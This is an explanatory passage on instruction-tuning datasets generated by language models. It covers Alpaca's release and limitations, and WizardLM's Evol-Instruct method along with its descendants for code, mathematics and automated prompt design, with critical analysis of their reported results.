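Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to text-davinci-003's style. The prompt's 100-word limit on answers probably contributed as well. Dubois and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 records. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, it listed work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence. After further training on human preferences, it also explained each cause. Its win rate with crowdworkers rose from 44% to 55%, though this may partly reflect their preference for longer answers.

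False answers were a more serious fault. Alpaca named Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, as the country's capital, although Dodoma had replaced it in 1974. Taori and colleagues described such *hallucination*, in which a model states something false as fact, as a common failure of Alpaca's, even compared with text-davinci-003. The same announcement reported the 90–89 result, so Alpaca could match its teacher in their preference test while making more factual errors. Later tests of models trained on a stronger model's outputs examined this gap between preference and accuracy more closely.

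Alpaca also produced toxic and stereotyped text, and it could write persuasive misinformation. The team restricted it to academic research, citing its lack of safety training, LLaMA's non-commercial licence and OpenAI's terms of use.

### The release and the end of the demo

The team released the data, the code that generated it and the training recipe. It asked Meta for guidance before releasing the model's parameters, and later published only the differences between Alpaca's parameters and LLaMA's. Anyone who already had LLaMA could add these differences to its parameters to recover Alpaca.

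Taori and colleagues recognised that publishing the recipe would show people, including those with bad intentions, how easily they could build such a model. They argued that this knowledge could also prompt quick defensive work, and that the benefits to research outweighed the risks. They thought that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and parameters would add little risk because the recipe was so simple. The low cost supports this argument for anyone with the skill to train a model. The argument is less convincing for people who could misuse a finished model but lack the skill to make one.

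For the demo, the team used OpenAI's moderation service to filter harmful content and added a watermark to the model's outputs. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets others detect, with some probability, that a text came from Alpaca. The team acknowledged that people could get around both measures by running the released parameters or training their own model.

The demo closed on 21 March 2023, eight days after the announcement. The team said it had mostly achieved its aim of making the research accessible, and cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Gizmodo also listed hallucinations as a reason, but the team did not mention them in its notice.

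The code and data stayed online. By early April, a spin-off called Alpaca-LoRA could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. Hashimoto told The Stanford Daily that his group had no plans to make more datasets of the same kind, since Alpaca's was "just a combination of known ideas". He thought the interesting work was developing methods on top of it.

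## How WizardLM rewrites instructions into harder ones

Most of Alpaca's instructions are easy. ChatGPT rated a sample of them for difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10, and they averaged 3.0, compared with 4.6 for user conversations from the website ShareGPT. A team from Microsoft and Peking University wanted harder instructions than either source offered. They argued that people tire of writing difficult instructions and produce too few, so the team used a model to write them.

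*WizardLM* (2023) presented the Evol-Instruct method. WizardLM is also the name of the model trained with it, a tuned LLaMA 7B. The conference version (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repeated the main experiments with a 13B model and added several new experiments.

### One round of rewriting

Evol-Instruct starts from a dataset $D^{(0)}$, here Alpaca's 52,000 records, and runs for four rounds. In each round the program takes every instruction through the same steps:

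1. It picks one of six prompts at random, each with the same probability. Five are for *in-depth evolving*, which makes the instruction harder. The sixth is for *in-breadth evolving*, which produces a new, rarer instruction in the same domain.
2. It sends ChatGPT this prompt with the current instruction $I^{(t)}$ and gets back a candidate $I'$.
3. It sends ChatGPT the candidate alone and gets back an answer $R'$.
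4. It runs four tests for failure on the candidate and its answer.
5. If the candidate passes, it joins the pool with its answer. If it fails, the old instruction goes back unchanged for another try in the next round.

The instruction that enters the next round is therefore

$$I^{(t+1)} = \begin{cases} I' & \text{if } (I', R') \text{ passes all four tests} \\ I^{(t)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

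The team used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's API) as both the *evolver*, which rewrites the instructions, and the *response generator*, which answers them. ChatGPT also decides the result of one of the four tests.

After the last round, the program merges the original records with those from all four rounds and shuffles them, so one Alpaca instruction can contribute up to five records, from the easy original to the latest rewrite, each with its own answer.

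Because WizardLM picks the prompt at random each round, an instruction has a $(5/6)^4$, or 48%, chance of going through four rounds without in-breadth evolving. If every rewrite succeeds, slightly more than half of the chains switch to a new task at least once, so a fourth-round instruction may have little in common with the Alpaca instruction it started from.

### The six prompts

| Operation | What ChatGPT has to do |
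|---|---|
| Add constraints | Add one more constraint or requirement |
| Deepening | Increase the depth and breadth of a question |
| Concretizing | Replace general concepts with more specific ones |
| Increase reasoning steps | If a few simple steps would solve the task, request multi-step reasoning |
| Complicate input | Add material such as XML data, a database table or program code |
| In-breadth evolving | Create a rarer instruction in the same domain, of similar length and difficulty |

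The first four prompts differ only in the sentence that describes the operation. Each tells ChatGPT to rewrite an instruction to make it "a bit harder to handle" for well-known AI systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. People must still be able to understand and answer the new version. ChatGPT must keep any table, code or other input, and may add only 10 to 20 words.

Xu and colleagues chose small steps because they expected that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student worse at everything else, but they did not test larger steps. Four rounds under the word limit can add 40 to 80 words to an instruction, so a one-line request can become a short paragraph.

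By contrast, the prompt for complicating the input has no word limit, and it includes worked examples because a description alone would not show ChatGPT what kind of data to add. In one example, the vague request "achieve the SQL query result" becomes a programmer's question with a sample table, the result the programmer wants and a query that seems too slow. Most of the other examples also read like posts on a programming help forum.

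The following table carries one instruction from Alpaca's data through four rounds. The rewrites are invented for illustration.

| Round | Operation | Instruction | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Give three tips for staying healthy. | 6 |
| 1 | Add constraints | Give three tips for staying healthy that cost nothing and take under ten minutes a day. | 16 |
| 2 | Concretizing | Give a 45-year-old nurse who works night shifts and has mild high blood pressure three tips for staying healthy that cost nothing and take under ten minutes a day. | 29 |
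| 3 | Increase reasoning steps | The same, plus: Rank them by likely benefit, and explain step by step how you weighed the evidence for each. | 46 |
| 4 | In-breadth evolving | Plan how a researcher wintering at an Antarctic station can keep up her vitamin D levels and a regular sleep pattern during four months without sunlight, using only stored food and indoor lighting. Explain which measure she should start first, and why. | 42 |

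With deepening, the first rewrite might instead have been a request to explain how each tip's importance changes with age. Complicating the input might have added a table of someone's meals and hours of sleep over a week and a request for tips based on it.

Almost any answer to the original instruction would be acceptable. By round 3, a good answer requires some knowledge of blood pressure, shift work and medical evidence, and ChatGPT is more likely to get something wrong. This risk is inherent in the method, because a successful rewrite is harder for ChatGPT to answer, and the student model is then trained to imitate ChatGPT's answer.

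Rewriting can also introduce errors into an instruction. Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with instructions derived from "1+1=?". One reads "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?", which has no answer because sound does not travel through a vacuum. Another is to prove that 1 + 1 = 2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture", but that conjecture is about writing even numbers as sums of two primes and has no bearing on the proof. A third contains Python code with `^2`, evidently meant as a square, but Python uses `**` for powers.

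### Four tests for failure

The program rejects a rewrite in any of these cases:

1. ChatGPT judges the old and new instructions to be equal, meaning that they have the same constraints and requirements and the same depth and breadth.
2. The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words. The team had noticed that such answers often meant that ChatGPT could not cope with the instruction.
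3. The answer consists only of punctuation and stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".
4. The new instruction contains phrases that ChatGPT has copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt" or "rewritten prompt".

None of these tests checks whether an answer is correct, so a confident wrong answer passes, as does a long apology. The question about light and sound in a vacuum would probably pass too, since it differs from the previous question and ChatGPT would give a substantial reply.

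The tests do not check whether the new instruction is harder, either. ChatGPT only has to judge that the two instructions differ, so an easier rewrite can pass. Unlike Self-Instruct and Alpaca, the program has no filter that compares a new instruction with the rest of the pool.

Three of the four tests take only a few lines of code in *evol_instruct*, an open-source version of the method from Argilla, a company that makes data tools. The code differs from the original in two places. It applies the "sorry" rule to the rewritten instruction instead of the answer, so it catches ChatGPT's refusals to rewrite but not its refusals to answer. Its test for empty text never rejects anything, because it compares a set of words with the number 0, and the two are never equal in Python.

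The WizardLM team's own released data also contain answers the "sorry" rule should have caught. Willison, in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, looked through the 70,000 records in May 2023. One record had an instruction to detect the most frequent digit in a text, followed by the text itself, "The answer is 1041." ChatGPT apologized in about 30 words and asked for the text, which it already had. The instruction looks like an original Alpaca record with its input joined on. If so, the program may not have checked the answer, because it tests only rewrites.

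Willison was examining a second version of the data, from which another developer had removed 15,026 records (21%) to get rid of refusals and moralizing. That share overstates how often ChatGPT refused, because the filter deleted every answer containing any phrase on a long list, including "I'm sorry," and the single word "respectful".

### From 52,000 instructions to 250,000, and down to 70,000

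The full run took

$$52{,}000 \times 4 \times 3 = 624{,}000$$

requests to ChatGPT. The 3 corresponds to the program's three uses of the model for each instruction in each round: rewriting, answering and comparing. Alpaca's program, which generated tasks in batches, needed only a few thousand. Evol-Instruct handles instructions one at a time, so it used well over 100 times as many requests for about five times as many instructions.

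The resulting set had about 250,000 instructions. Four rounds could have produced at most 208,000 new ones, so the total must include the original 52,000. That leaves about 198,000 successful rewrites, a failure rate of about 5%, though all these figures are rounded. The tests check so little that a low failure rate is weak evidence that the rewrites were good. An early README for the project, *WizardLM* (2023), put the full set at about 300,000, which is more than four rounds could yield.

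The team trained its main model on a random sample of 70,000 of these records, to match the size of the training set for Vicuna, another tuned version of LLaMA. Vicuna's set consisted of about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, so people had written its instructions. In a random draw from the whole pool, about a fifth of WizardLM's instructions would have been unchanged from Alpaca. The README lists gpt-3.5-turbo as the source of every answer in the file, so the answers to those instructions were new.

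The team trained LLaMA 7B for three passes through the data, with 64 records per update and the same learning rate as Alpaca, $2 \times 10^{-5}$. This took about 3,280 updates, compared with 1,220 for Alpaca. Each record could be up to 2,048 tokens, four times Alpaca's limit, which left room for the longer answers that complicated instructions require. Training the later 13B model took 140 hours on eight V100 GPUs.

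### Whether the instructions became harder

Xu and colleagues checked how difficult the rewritten instructions were by having them rated from 1 to 10. ChatGPT rated the instructions from each round, and GPT-4 and five people also rated a sample of 600.

| Rater | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.00 | 4.63 | 5.48 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 7.08 |
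| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 4.31 | 4.68 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| People | 3.15 | 4.55 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.82 |

All three raters ranked the sets in the same order, with each round harder than the one before. In a separate check of 300 pairs of instructions, ChatGPT agreed with the majority of the five people on which instruction was harder about as well as the people agreed with one another. Kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.66 between ChatGPT and the majority and 0.68 among the people.

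Most of the increase in difficulty came in the first round, which added 2.4 points in the human ratings. The next three rounds added 1.3 points combined. In-breadth evolving slows the increase because its prompt specifies an instruction of similar difficulty. The scale also ends at 10, which leaves less room for ratings to rise in later rounds.

Instructions that are already hard may also be more difficult to rewrite well. Argilla's tutorial on the method, *Create an evol-instruct dataset*, describes an attempt to start from a dataset with more complex instructions than Alpaca's. The attempt produced few new instructions, and they were poor or contained hallucinations. Alpaca's simple tasks may therefore have suited the method unusually well.

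GPT-4's difficulty ratings rose much less than ChatGPT's. GPT-4 rated the first round only slightly harder than ShareGPT, at 4.68 against 4.31. The evolved instructions may have been hard mainly for models of ChatGPT's strength, which was the aim of the rewriting prompts.

### Against Vicuna and ChatGPT

The team built its own test set for the 7B model because existing ones contained few difficult instructions. It collected 218 real instructions from sources such as GitHub, ShareGPT, Reddit and Discord, covering 29 skills from debugging code to academic writing. Ten annotators ranked the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Ties were possible, so the two win rates in a comparison do not add up to 100%.

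The team also used Vicuna's test set, which has 80 questions and covers nine skills. *WizardLM* gives these results for the 7B model:

| Opponent | Test items | WizardLM's win rate minus the opponent's | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Team's own set, 218 items | +12.4 points | ±11 |
| Vicuna 7B | Vicuna's set, 80 items | +3.8 points | ±18 |
| ChatGPT | Team's own set, 218 items | −12.8 points (28.0% against 40.8%) | ±11 |
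| ChatGPT | Hardest items in the team's set | +7.9 points (42.9% against 35.0%) | ±21 |

The margins in the last column are not from the paper. If one model wins a share $w$ of $n$ comparisons and the other wins a share $l$, the 95% margin on the difference is about

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w - l)^2}{n}}$$

For the two Vicuna rows, the calculation assumes as many ties as in the full comparison with ChatGPT.

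WizardLM leads Vicuna by 27 items out of 218 on the WizardLM team's own test set, just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. On Vicuna's test set it leads by three items out of 80, which is no evidence of a difference. The results may differ because WizardLM's advantage is mainly on difficult instructions, which are rarer in Vicuna's set, or because the instructions the team collected for its own test happened to suit its model. The team's choice of sources did not obviously favour WizardLM, since some of the instructions came from ShareGPT, which was also the source of Vicuna's training data.

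WizardLM's most striking result was that it beat ChatGPT on the hardest items, those with a difficulty rating of 8 or more. This would mean that a 7B student model had outperformed its own teacher on difficult tasks, but the evidence is very weak because the 7.9-point lead is smaller than the margin of error. If the 218 items were spread evenly over the ten difficulty levels, about 65 would fall in the top three, which gives the 21-point margin in the table. Even if all 218 items were in the hard group, the margin would be about 12 points.

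Another problem is that the team selected the hard items using difficulty ratings from ChatGPT, which was also one of the two models being compared. If ChatGPT gives high ratings to instructions it handles badly, the hard subset will contain more of its weak spots than of WizardLM's. Nobody measured this effect, but ratings from people or from GPT-4 would have avoided it.

GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answers above WizardLM's on the hard items, where the annotators had preferred WizardLM's. Over the whole test set, GPT-4's grades put WizardLM at 78% of ChatGPT's score, with particular weakness in code and mathematics. The annotators may have been more impressed by layout, or GPT-4 may have given longer answers higher grades. The disagreement is a reason not to rely on either verdict for the hard items.

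WizardLM reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's score on 17 of the 29 skills. The 218 items average only seven or eight per skill, so these figures are rough. If the overall average of 78% weights every skill equally, WizardLM averaged at most about 61% on the other 12.

The team described its results with some caution. In the April 2023 *WizardLM* README, it acknowledged that the model trailed ChatGPT on the test set as a whole and said it was still in a "baby state". The same page links to an unofficial video presenting WizardLM as a 7B model that can beat ChatGPT. Argilla's tutorial later went further, claiming that WizardLM beat ChatGPT in both human and automatic evaluations, though the overall results of neither evaluation support this. Xu and colleagues left the win on hard items out of the 2024 version's abstract and list of main findings.

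### What the comparison with ShareGPT isolates

The 2023 paper concluded from its comparison with Vicuna that evolved instructions were better than human-written ones. The comparison is well matched on the surface, since both models started from LLaMA 7B and each was trained on 70,000 examples with answers from ChatGPT. The obvious difference is who wrote the instructions.

Vicuna and WizardLM also differ in other ways. Vicuna's examples are conversations, often with more than one exchange, while WizardLM's are single instructions with one answer, so the same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text. Vicuna's answers, taken from ShareGPT, came from the ChatGPT website at various times, while WizardLM's came from the API. Each team also used its own training code and settings.

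The datasets also differ in topic. Xu and colleagues used ChatGPT to identify mathematical questions in samples of 2,000 instructions, and these made up 11.8% of Alpaca's sample and 4.3% of ShareGPT's. A student model could improve at mathematics simply because its dataset contains more of it.

ShareGPT is also a weak stand-in for human writing. Its users asked ChatGPT for help with whatever they needed and then chose which conversations to share, whereas OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT were trying to write good training data. Beating Vicuna shows at most that evolved instructions were more useful than the ShareGPT conversations.

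The 2024 paper has a cleaner comparison. Xu and colleagues extended Alpaca's data to 70,000 records, replaced text-davinci-003's answers with ChatGPT's and trained LLaMA 13B on the result. This new Alpaca and the 13B WizardLM had the same base model, number of examples and teacher for the answers, and their instructions came from the same kind of data. The main remaining difference is the evolution of the instructions, which also tends to produce longer answers. The team also evolved 70,000 ShareGPT instructions, which allows a before-and-after comparison with Vicuna.

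### The larger tests of 2024

Xu and colleagues report an average over nine tests, but GPT-4 judges the answers in three of them: AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and WizardEval, the new name for the team's set of 218 instructions. So the first column of scores in the table below averages only the other six, which are HumanEval, GSM8K and four multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, science, common sense and resistance to popular falsehoods. WizardEval scores are percentages of ChatGPT's score.

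| Model | Six tests without a GPT-4 judge | HumanEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | WizardEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 13B, with ChatGPT's answers | 38.9 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 33.3 | 76.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 45.3 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 70.4 | 86.9 |
| WizardLM 13B | 50.5 | 24.0 | 37.2 | 75.3 | 89.1 |
| WizardLM 13B, from ShareGPT instructions | 50.6 | 25.0 | 31.5 | 86.3 | 99.3 |
| WizardLM 13B, with all 250,000 records | 51.5 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 78.1 | 90.3 |
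| WizardLM 13B, with Llama 2 in place of ChatGPT | 48.3 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 70.5 | 84.5 |
| ChatGPT | 69.4 | 48.1 | 80.8 | 89.4 | 100 |

Evolving the instructions helped in the cleaner comparison. WizardLM solved 37.2% of the GSM8K problems and the new Alpaca solved 8.4%, a gap that a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain. Evolved data also helped a different base model, Mistral 7B, raising its GSM8K score from 32.1 to 59.5 and its HumanEval score from 19.2 to 37.8.

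Part of WizardLM's lead over Alpaca on HumanEval exists because training on Alpaca's data made LLaMA worse. A later README for the project lists the untuned LLaMA 13B at 15.8%, above both the new Alpaca (9.2%) and Vicuna (12.5%). WizardLM scored about 8 points higher than the untuned model, compared with about 15 points higher than the new Alpaca.

Evolving the ShareGPT instructions doubled the HumanEval score from Vicuna's 12.5% to 25.0% and raised the GSM8K score by 7 points. This result weakens the original contrast between human and machine writing, because rewriting improved both kinds of instruction. Xu and colleagues concluded that ShareGPT was the better starting point, but the ShareGPT version's whole advantage comes from the three tests that GPT-4 judged. The two versions of WizardLM are practically equal on the other six tests, at 50.6 and 50.5.

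The same model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on WizardEval but solved about half as many programming problems and fewer than half as many mathematics problems, so a high WizardEval score is weak evidence that a model equals ChatGPT. The later README reports that a 30B WizardLM reached 97.8% of ChatGPT's score on the team's test set. That model solved 37.8% of HumanEval problems, compared with 48.1% for ChatGPT in the conference paper. The 78% figure for the original 7B model probably overstated its ability too.

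Using all 250,000 records instead of 70,000 raised the average over all nine tests only slightly, from 58.96 to 60.30. When Xu and colleagues tested the 70,000-record model at three points late in its training, its average varied between 57.92 and 58.96, so a gain of 1.3 points is not much larger than ordinary fluctuation. Dubois and colleagues had similarly found that 10,000 Alpaca records were about as good as 52,000.

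The choice of round mattered more. Xu and colleagues trained separate models on the original data and on the data from each of the four rounds, using about 52,000 records for each model, and the average score rose with every round. But the instructions became longer as well as harder, and in-breadth evolving kept adding new topics, so the experiment doesn't show whether difficulty or variety produced the gains.

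The method also works without ChatGPT. When the team replaced it with the chat version of Llama 2 70B, whose parameters anyone could download from Meta, the student's average on the six tests fell from 50.5 to 48.3 but stayed above Vicuna's 45.3. The starting instructions were Alpaca's, so they still came from an OpenAI model.

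## Evolving instructions for code, mathematics and agents

In 2023, members of the WizardLM team adapted Evol-Instruct to programming and then to mathematics, with new prompts for rewriting the instructions each time. A later Microsoft project had a model write the prompts instead. By 2026, developers were using models to rewrite whole tasks, including software and tests, for AI agents to practise on.

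### Why the chat prompts did not carry over

WizardLM's six prompts make general requests harder, but the ways to make a request harder depend on its subject. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* that asking for a shorter running time or less memory use makes sense for a program but not for a chat.

General rewriting prompts can also break a task. A request for health tips stays answerable when someone adds a condition, but a mathematics problem needs consistent numbers and a definite answer. Zeng and colleagues tried a general prompt on 200 GSM8K word problems. Some rewrites changed the core of the problem, added irrelevant details or contradicted the original. Others required incorrect or unrealistic calculations.

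### WizardCoder's five operations

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, started from Code Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 programming tasks with answers. Their prompt asks ChatGPT to make a programming question a bit more difficult and suggests one of five methods:

- Add constraints, in about 10 words.
- Replace a common requirement with a rarer, more specific one.
- Add reasoning steps if a few steps would solve the problem.
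- Supply faulty code as a misleading reference.
- Set stricter limits on running time or memory, but not often.

The faulty code and the limits on time and memory are specific to programming. The other methods resemble WizardLM's in-depth operations, and none corresponds to in-breadth evolving.

The published examples show that rewriting can make a task longer without making it much harder. One example begins as a database query for all items in the category "clothes". Over three rounds it gains conditions on brand, price and colour, then a sort order and a limit of ten results. Most of these changes only add a line to the query. Another example begins as a Java class that stores students and their courses, and ends as a library system with rules about borrowing books. The rewriting can therefore produce a different task even without an in-breadth prompt.

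WizardLM always ran for four rounds, but Luo and colleagues used test results to decide when to stop. After each round they trained a model on all the data so far and tested it on 400 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The score peaked after three rounds, and the final dataset had about 78,000 records.

Training on this data raised the HumanEval score of StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter base model for code, from 33.6% to 57.3%, and that of CodeLlama-Python 34B from 53.7% to 71.5%. The 34B WizardCoder beat ChatGPT by two problems out of 164 (64.6% to 63.4%) on HumanEval+, a version with many more test cases per problem.

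To find out whether the gain came merely from having more data, the team trained StarCoder separately on each round's records:

| Training data | Records | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Code Alpaca | 20,000 | 45.7 |
| Round 1 only | 18,800 | 56.1 |
| Round 2 only | 19,700 | 53.0 |
| Round 3 only | 19,300 | 54.3 |
| Round 4 only | 19,000 | 51.2 |

More data cannot explain the 10-point jump from the original tasks to round 1. Luo and colleagues attribute it to more complex instructions, but the later rounds, which should be harder still, did no better than the first. The gap between rounds 1 and 4 is only eight problems and may be due to chance. Better answers are another possible cause of the jump, because ChatGPT answered the evolved tasks, while the original records probably kept their older answers.

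The team also checked whether evolution had made the training tasks more like the HumanEval test problems. For each problem, they retrieved the closest training task from each round and had GPT-4 rate the similarity. The ratings stayed low and did not rise over successive rounds.

### WizardMath's easier and harder problems

*WizardMath* (2023) keeps *upward evolution*, which makes a problem harder, and adds *downward evolution*, which makes a problem easier or replaces it with an easier one on another topic. The easier problems give the data a wider range of difficulty.

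Both prompts tell GPT-4 to list the parts of the problem it could change, plan changes to at least three of them, write the new version and review it for anything unreasonable. A harder version may add at most 30 words and an easier one at most 20.

The team started from about 15,000 training problems, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. It ran two downward and three upward rounds, with six rewrites of each problem per round. Together with the originals, this makes

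$$15{,}000 + 15{,}000 \times 5 \times 6 = 465{,}000$$

problems. Removing 17,000 duplicates and another 30,000 to avoid overlap with the test sets left 418,000, and GPT-4 wrote a step-by-step answer to each.

The review step missed some faults. One original problem describes a 10-foot snake whose head is a tenth of its length and asks for the length of the rest. In the evolved version, the head is "a certain fraction" of the length and the length is an unspecified positive integer, so the problem has no definite answer. Another original problem asks for the smallest positive integer whose cube ends in 888, which is 192. The evolved version adds that the number or its cube (the wording is ambiguous) must be divisible by 3, but both already are. *WizardMath* presents both evolved versions as examples of greater complexity and diversity.

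The team trained a base model on the original problems plus different rounds of evolved ones. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems only | 59.7 | 15.1 |
| Plus the first downward round | 71.9 | 30.3 |
| Plus the first upward round | 73.7 | 33.4 |
| Plus the third upward round | 70.2 | 30.9 |
| Plus both downward rounds | 74.5 | 34.7 |
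| Plus all three upward rounds | 78.6 | 42.5 |
| Plus all five rounds | 81.2 | 46.2 |

Adding easier problems helped almost as much as adding harder ones, so greater difficulty cannot be the main reason for the first improvement. The evolved problems also added more data and came with worked answers from GPT-4, whereas people had written the original solutions. As with WizardCoder, when the team added only one upward round, the first helped more than the third.

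#### Scoring the questions and the steps

After this training, the team continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and two other models set the reward for each.

The *instruction reward model* scores the question. To train it, GPT-4 ranked sets of problems by how hard and how clearly defined they were. For a pair in which GPT-4 ranked problem *j* above problem *k*, the loss is

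$$-\log \sigma(r_j - r_k - m)$$

where *r* is a problem's score, *m* is a fixed margin and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the better problem scores higher by more than the margin.

The *process reward model* scores each step of the answer. The answer's score is that of its worst step, and the final reward is the product of the two scores:

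$$r = r_{\text{question}} \times \min_i r_{\text{step } i}$$

In one test problem, a farm and a zoo have 120 animals between them, but the model's solution omits the zoo's 20 sheep and arrives at 100. The first six steps are correct and score at least 0.92. The last three score 0.11, 0.10 and 0.06, so the answer as a whole gets 0.06. A reward model that scores only the complete answer gives it 0.89.

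Every answer to a question shares the same question score, so that score cannot be used to tell a good answer from a bad one. It gives more weight to answers to clear, difficult problems and less to answers to badly defined ones.

Reinforcement learning with step scores alone raised a Mistral 7B model's accuracy from 82.8% to 87.2% on GSM8K and from 48.1% to 52.7% on MATH. Adding question scores raised accuracy further, to 90.7% on GSM8K and 55.4% on MATH.

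The original training problems came from these benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from practice with the same kinds of question. But the model also improved on seven other mathematics tests, averaging 45.7%, compared with 13.4% for untuned Mistral, 37.9% for GPT-3.5 and 49.5% for GPT-4.

### Auto Evol-Instruct writes its own prompt

Zeng and colleagues automated the work of designing prompts for each subject. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, uses one model as the evolver and another, the *optimizer*, to improve the evolver's prompt. It needs only about 2,000 of the original instructions to develop the prompt:

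1. The starting prompt applies to any subject. It has the evolver list ways to make the instruction harder, plan which ones to use, rewrite the instruction with 10 to 20 extra words, and review the result.
2. The evolver rewrites a small batch of instructions several times in a row.
3. The optimizer reads the whole history of each instruction and names the faults, such as a rewrite that is no more complex than the original.
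4. The optimizer revises the prompt to correct these faults, for example by adding a rule that complexity must increase. It repeats the analysis and revision several times, with some randomness, to produce several candidate prompts.
5. The evolver tries each candidate on a separate set of instructions and answers the rewritten versions. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest failure rate and returns to step 2.

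The failure rate of a candidate prompt *e* is

$$\lambda(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{r \in R_e} F(r)$$

where *D* is the separate set of instructions, $R_e$ is the set of answers to their rewritten versions, and $F(r)$ is 1 if an answer shows that the rewrite failed and 0 otherwise. Simple rules decide this. An answer counts as a failure if, for instance, it begins with "Sure" and ends with a question mark, or if it contains "please provide", because the rewrite has probably left out something necessary. With 200 instructions and 14 such answers, the failure rate is 7%.

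The process stops when the failure rate no longer falls or after a set number of steps. The evolver then applies the final prompt to the full dataset.

The goal is to find the prompt whose data produce the best student, but doing this directly would require training a student for every candidate prompt. Measuring the failure rate takes much less compute, though it doesn't count a contradictory problem as a failure if the evolver answers it confidently.

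The main experiment used GPT-4 as both evolver and optimizer and started from 10,000 ShareGPT conversations, 7,000 GSM8K problems or 20,000 Code Alpaca tasks. In the table, "hand-written" refers to the earlier Evol-Instruct prompts.

| Student and test | Original data | Hand-written evolution | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.51 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | 84.08 | 86.67 | 84.41 |
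| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 56.90 | 63.15 | 70.74 |
| CodeLlama-Python 13B, HumanEval | 57.90 | 61.59 | 65.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, MT-Bench | 7.65 | 7.76 | 8.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, AlpacaEval | 87.98 | 89.50 | 91.37 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, GSM8K | 70.60 | 79.15 | 82.49 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, HumanEval | 72.00 | 73.20 | 77.40 |

The automated prompts beat the hand-written ones in every row except AlpacaEval with Mistral 7B. This comparison is fairly well controlled, since both used GPT-4 and the same starting data. The gain over the original data is harder to interpret, because evolution also replaced the original answers.

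Evolving ShareGPT instructions with hand-written prompts lowered Mistral 7B's MT-Bench score from 6.88 to 6.80. A change this small on 80 questions is probably noise, but it shows that evolution does not reliably improve chat data. The ShareGPT instructions were already harder than Alpaca's, which may have left less room for improvement.

Some of the advantage comes from the starting prompt rather than the optimization. When GPT-3.5 evolved the instructions, GSM8K scores were 61.4 with the hand-written prompts, 62.7 with the starting prompt and 64.4 after optimization. On MT-Bench, with Alpaca's data, the scores were 6.31, 6.60 and 6.71 in the same order, so the starting prompt accounted for most of the gain there.

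As optimization of the prompt continued, the student's GSM8K score rose at first but fell quickly after 12 steps. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the prompt had accumulated superfluous rules. Choosing the candidate prompt with the lowest failure rate did not prevent the decline, so a low failure rate is not enough to identify a good prompt.

### Whether a stronger model rewrites better

Zeng and colleagues also found that using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 as the evolver raised the student's GSM8K score from 61.4 to 63.2 with the hand-written prompts, and from 64.4 to 70.7 with the automated ones. In WizardCoder's similar comparison, using GPT-4 raised the 15B model's HumanEval score from 59.8 to 62.2, a difference of four problems.

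A stronger evolver thus seems better, but in Auto Evol-Instruct the evolver also answers the instructions. Switching to GPT-4 therefore improves the answers too, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the evolved instructions.

Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did separate them in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*. They had small and large models from the same families rewrite instructions from Alpaca, GSM8K and Code Alpaca, and used a single model, Qwen2.5 72B, to answer all the rewritten instructions. They then trained six different base models on each version of the data.

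The table gives the average scores of the six students, calculated from the published results. IFEval tests whether a response meets requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The IFEval scores are the share of prompts for which the response met every requirement.

| Evolver | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 55.2 | 8.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 57.0 | 9.8 | 43.0 |
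| Qwen2 72B | 34.8 | 56.7 | 8.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 37.2 | 58.6 | 9.2 | 43.1 |

The small evolver produced better data on average in all eight comparisons. Most differences are only one to three points, and some students did better with the large evolver's data. But even a tie would matter, because an 8B model is much cheaper to run than a 70B one.

Hui and colleagues attribute the result to the large models' greater confidence. The 70B model tended to give its most likely next token a higher probability than the 8B model did. Its rewrites were therefore more predictable, while the small model's were more varied and more difficult. The measured probabilities fit this explanation, but they do not prove that variety caused the better scores.

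The small model's rewrites eventually became too hard. In the third round, Qwen2.5 72B rated nearly 70% of those based on Alpaca's data "very hard", and the student's scores for following instructions and writing code fell sharply, though its mathematics scores did not. The smallest students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, also did slightly worse on IFEval with the small model's data, perhaps because the instructions were too hard for them.

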